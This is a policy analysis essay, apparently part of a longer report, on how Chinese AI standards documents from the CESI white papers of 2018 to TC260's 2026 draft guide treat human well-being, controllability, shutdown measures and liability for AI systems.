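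The list does not include controllability as a separate item, although the white paper mentions it as a separate concern in international standards. It appears only in the definition of transparency, which includes remaining "visible and controllable" during design, training, testing and deployment. The rest of the definition is about visibility. Users should be able to get information on a model's structure, parameters, inputs and outputs, so that others can audit and trace its development. I think it is a mistake to treat controllability as part of transparency. An engineer may be able to read every parameter of a model without knowing how to change its behaviour, and a factory worker can press the emergency stop on a robot without knowing anything about its software.

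The 2023 edition is much more concrete than its predecessors about how people put values into a machine. CESI's 2018 edition gave no method, but in 2023 Yao and colleagues describe one. People write sample conversations to train the model further, then rank several of its answers to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a second model that scores answers. They then train the first model to give answers that score highly, in the hope that its answers will be correct, useful and harmless.

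This makes it harder to avoid the question of whose values count, because somebody has to do the ranking. Yao and colleagues observe that developers train models on the answers they consider right, and that political and moral questions often have no answer that the whole world accepts. That describes the problem fairly, but they treat it mainly as a danger from outside, in which a model whose output contradicts China's social consensus and public morals could damage the country's ideological security. This changes the standard of comparison from most humans to one country. They don't discuss who decides what the Chinese consensus is, or what a model should do when Chinese users disagree.

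The proposals closely match the risks. They include agreed definitions and measures for the security attributes, protection for what users type in, guidance on defending AI services from attack, and methods of security evaluation. For generative AI, they include standards on the security of training data and on manual labelling, in which people write and rank answers. They also include standards on synthetic media and on automated decisions that use personal information.

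Progress since 2018 had been slow. The appendix lists only four Chinese standards specifically on AI security, apart from a longer list on related subjects like face recognition. A national standard for evaluating the security of machine learning algorithms was awaiting approval, one on computing platforms was out for comment, and one on management systems had only just become a project. The fourth, on assessing an organization's ability to manage AI risk, was the only one in force, and it is voluntary because it is a group standard. It probably grew out of the risk model in CESI's 2021 edition, though the title had changed.

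## What later Chinese guidelines and standards took up

CESI's plan for AI standards remained a research institute's proposal until July 2020, when SAC and four other government bodies (the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state planning commission, the science ministry and the industry ministry) issued guidelines for a national system of AI standards. A new edition followed in June 2024. Both editions keep most of the structure that CESI drew up in 2018. The two ethical principles had much less influence, and later rules on human well-being, responsibility and control seem to draw more on other documents.

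### Six parts, then eight, then seven

| | 2018 white paper | 2020 guidelines | 2024 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | CESI | Five government bodies | Four government bodies |
| Number of parts | Six | Eight | Seven |
| Name of the last part | Safety/ethics | Security and ethics | Safety/governance |
| What it covers | Safety, ethics, privacy | Security and privacy protection; ethics | Safety; governance, including ethics |
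| Ethics standards it calls for | Ethical design | Ethics of AI in fields such as healthcare and emergency response | Ethics risk assessment, ethics review, tests of fairness and explainability |

The 2020 system has eight parts, in CSET's translation, because its drafters split two of CESI's six parts, those on platforms and key technologies, in two. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the industry ministry issued with three other bodies, put both pairs back together and added a part on manufacturing. The other six parts are much the same as CESI's and in the same order. The 2024 list of key technologies adds large models, AI agents and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body), and drops quantum and brain-inspired computing.

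The targets changed too. In 2020 the government wanted preparatory research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, including some on ethics. By 2023 it wanted a basic system in place, with priority for ten fields such as manufacturing, finance, healthcare and justice. The 2024 targets, all for 2026, are larger:

- at least 50 new national and industry standards
- more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards
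- a Chinese part in writing at least 20 international standards

None of these numbers is tied to safety. Officials could meet all three without a single new standard on safety or ethics.

The 2020 entry on ethics has little detail. It covers the effects of AI services on "traditional moral ethics and the legal order" and names healthcare, transport and emergency rescue as the main fields for research, but proposes no method for judging any of them. Security, by contrast, has six subdivisions and examples as specific as smart door locks.

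By 2024 the heading no longer included the word "ethics". In the Chinese text, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), it reads 安全/治理 (safety/governance). But the entry itself is more useful than the one it replaced, because it calls for ways to assess ethical risks, review projects, and test systems for fairness and explainability. The white paper's university admissions example needed such a fairness test. Neither edition's safety category includes a standard on liability or on people's ability to stop a system.

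### How much came from CESI

The best evidence that CESI shaped the guidelines is in passages unrelated to ethics. For agriculture, the 2018 white paper called for urgent standards on smart sensors, narrowband networks, data models for predicting pests, and interfaces for data platforms. The 2020 guidelines list the same four needs in the same order. For service robots, both texts list hardware interfaces, safe use and modes of interaction, function sets, operating system frameworks and cloud platforms, also in the same order. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written such similar lists independently.

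The six subdivisions in the security half of the 2020 category match, one for one, the system that TC260 proposed in its 2019 white paper on AI security, which CESI helped write. The 2024 edition keeps all six and adds two more, one of them for labels that identify AI-generated content.

This doesn't quite prove that the government's drafters worked from the white papers. They could have drawn on earlier research on the standards system, which was done under the guidance of SAC and the industry ministry before the first paper, according to the preface of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018). But CESI published the results and ran the General Working Group's secretariat, so it almost certainly influenced the structure.

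State television interviewed CESI's Dong Jian as a main drafter of the 2024 guidelines. Dong had also contributed to CESI's 2021 white paper and was secretary-general of the national AI standards subcommittee when it first met, as the news site Huanqiu reported. By 2021 the government's guidelines were also influencing the white papers, since that year's white paper followed guidelines the government had already issued.

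SESEC (2020) described the government's framework as a "significant improvement and refinement" of CESI's and counted 63 kinds of standards in it. SESEC added that CESI's white paper could serve only as a general reference, while five central regulators backed the new framework.

The case that the white papers influenced the guidelines is much weaker on ethics. The State Council's 2017 plan had already given government a role in making ethical rules. In the summer of 2017, the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC surveyed its groups about AI, including ethics, privacy and traceability. The programme for its new AI subcommittee, SC 42, covered trustworthiness and social concerns. CESI reported all of this in 2018. Chinese officials would probably have included a category for safety and ethics even if CESI had not suggested one. Neither edition of the guidelines contains the principle of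 human interest or of liability.

### The principles of 2019

A more likely ancestor of China's later AI ethics is the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by a national expert committee separate from CESI. The eight principles are:

1. harmony and friendliness
2. fairness and justice
3. inclusivity and sharing
4. respect for privacy
5. safety and controllability
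6. shared responsibility
7. open collaboration
8. agile governance

On human interest, the committee asks AI developers to start from the aim of "enhancing the common well-being of humanity". "Common" is more inclusive than "most humans", the phrase in the white paper's safety section. The committee applies this broader aim by asking developers to eliminate bias from data, algorithms and products, and by calling for AI to help disadvantaged groups adapt. It also makes respect for human rights a premise of AI development, whereas CESI had listed human rights as one of several aims. However, the same clause makes the security of society a premise too, and the committee doesn't say which takes priority when they conflict.

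The principle of shared responsibility calls for a mechanism to clarify what developers, users and "beneficiaries" are each responsible for. The addition of "beneficiaries" matters because the word could cover a company that profits from a system without building or running it. The 2019 text is otherwise vaguer than CESI's, because it omits the most practical parts of the liability principle, which concern compensation, business records and trade secrets.

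The committee made controllability a principle, which CESI had not done. It wrote that AI systems should "continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability". This sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by making each version slightly easier to control than the last, however hard the first one was to control. The committee doesn't define the term either.

In September 2021 the committee that issued the 2019 principles published a code of ethics, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. According to its preamble, the code is meant to carry out the 2017 plan and put the 2019 principles into practice in more detail. The basic requirements include human well-being, controllability and responsibility. The code's term for well-being is 福祉, whereas CESI's principle used 利益 (interests).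 Committee members may well have read the white paper, but the only evidence is the resemblance between the texts.

Controllability also has Xi Jinping's backing. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which he proposed in October 2023, calls for AI technology to become steadily safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. CAICT (2024), a research institute under the industry ministry, begins its report on AI risk, *人工智能风险治理报告*, with the initiative. The 2024 guidelines name the initiative among the policies they implement, but their list of governance standards omits controllability while including reliability and fairness.

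### From principles to requirements

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has gone further in turning these ideas into instructions. It began in January 2021 with a non-binding guide that recommends practices for preventing ethical risks in AI. According to SESEC, the guide is for organizations and individuals who research, design, make or deploy AI, and the risks it addresses include "blurring the boundaries of responsibility". SESEC saw the guide as a change of direction because earlier Chinese work on AI standards had focused on technology and its applications.

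TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is broader, combining principles, including a people-centred approach, with safety guidelines that apply mainly to the private sector. Version 2.0 sorts risks into those inside the technology, those that come from using it, and the wider effects of its use. This classification helps organizations plan, but inspectors can't use it to decide whether a product passes. Version 2.0 also defines an AI agent as a system that can perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act on its own to reach a goal.

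Two national standards from 2025 deal with generative AI. GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard, sets basic security requirements for services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public. It covers training data sources, safeguards against illegal or false output, and monitoring of services in operation. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory standard, specifies how to label AI-generated content.

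In January 2026, TC260 put out for comment a draft guide to the secure use of AI, with CESI first among its drafters. The draft reflects this difference by telling organizations to "refer to" most standards but to "satisfy" the labelling standard. The guide itself would rank below both kinds of standard because it is advice from the committee's secretariat. But it covers all three ideas that the white papers had left vague, and is much more specific about them.

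**Human interest.** The draft opens with the principle that AI should benefit humanity, serve society and support sustainable development. In 2018, CESI gave the practical duties to lawmakers, educators and the public. Under the draft, an organization that wants to use AI has to identify the social value of doing so beforehand. It should study the effects on ethics, the economy and society and decide whether the project is necessary and reasonable. The draft still doesn't specify whose interests count, and it leaves the organization to assess its own project.

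The draft's last principle is to "ensure that ultimate control of AI belongs to humans". This means control over a running system, which CESI's 2018 text had raised as a problem and then dropped. Under the draft, planners of applications that could affect life or property should provide for a one-click takeover, a return to an earlier version, and an emergency shutdown. Machines that share physical space with people should have an off switch that is easy to operate by hand.

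An inspector could check these measures, but the draft's list of tests doesn't include them. The listed tests cover whether a machine bumps into things, shakes violently or freezes, and whether a system for major decisions withstands tampering with its input. The draft doesn't require testers to try the shutdown button, and it sets no time within which a system must stop.

A shutdown button also addresses only one kind of loss of control, bad behaviour by a system that people can still operate. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of "loss of control". It distinguishes two meanings: a system no longer behaves according to its rules or people's wishes, or people can no longer operate and manage it.

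On liability, later Chinese guidance says each organization should name a "first responsible person" for the security of an AI application and set out who is responsible at each stage, from planning to retirement. The organization should also record key decisions, such as the choice of model and data sources, so that investigators can trace responsibility after a serious incident. The white paper included a duty to keep records, and the later guidance specifies what to record.

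The draft also links responsibility to competence. Organizations grade each application on a five-level risk scale, and every party that builds or runs it needs a security rating at least as high as that grade. If a hospital's diagnostic system were graded level four and its supplier were rated level three (my example), the supplier would have to raise its rating or the hospital would have to find another supplier. This is the clearest pass-or-fail rule in the document, although it depends on separate national standards for the grades and the ratings.

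Because AI remains hard to explain and responsibility for accidents is hard to assign, the drafters encourage organizations to arrange unconditional relief in advance wherever AI could injure people. Victims of a major accident would receive help at once, without having to give reasons.

In 2018, CESI called explanation crucial to liability. Eight years later, TC260 proposed helping victims without waiting for an explanation. This is a sensible but limited response to the black box problem. The relief is humanitarian and voluntary, so it gives victims no right to compensation. It covers only major accidents that cause physical harm, so the applicant who lost her university place to a biased model would not qualify. The draft also doesn't specify who should pay when several companies contributed to the system.

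A binding rule may instead come from SAC's 2026 plan for mandatory standards, which includes one on AI agents. A working way to stop an agent would be an obvious requirement, and a mandatory standard could make it a condition of sale.

### Who writes the standards now

CESI is still central to the work, but it has more competition. It leads the group that drafts basic AI standards and manages China's work with SC 42, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group*. It also drafts standards unrelated to ethics. In March 2025 CESA, an electronics standards association, published a list of new projects, *中国电子工业标准化技术协会 2024 年第十一批团体标准项目汇总表*, and CESI comes first among the drafters of each of the first seven. Three of these cover the architecture and functions of AI agents and the platforms they run on. The others cover computing, chips, computer vision and finance.

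The industry ministry, CESI's parent, has planned a separate AI standards committee. Its remit includes risk prevention, safety governance and technology ethics, and the ministry's plan places its secretariat at CAICT. That gives China at least three committees whose work covers AI safety: the new one, TC260, and the AI subcommittee where Dong Jian was secretary-general. The General Working Group is supposed to coordinate them, which the new committee will make harder.

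CESI's view of priorities has also moved. Its July 2025 presentation, published by SESEC (2025), includes the heading "Global AI Focus Shifts from Safety Regulation to AI Innovation and Development". CESI was describing a global trend rather than announcing a policy, but the 2024 guidelines have a similar emphasis. Their stated goal is to seize the opportunities of the AI industry.

It is harder to tell how far companies follow these standards. The target of 1,000 companies measures participation, because it counts those that promote and apply standards. A firm could count towards the total by sending staff to a training course and adopting one standard on data formats, without ever testing a product for bias. Dong Jian told state television that standards help to set the threshold for entering a market, and that rules on safety and governance can draw technical red lines. Recommended standards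 can do this only if regulators or large customers insist on them. Companies are more likely to follow the labelling standard, because it is mandatory and outsiders can check for a label without seeing inside the model.
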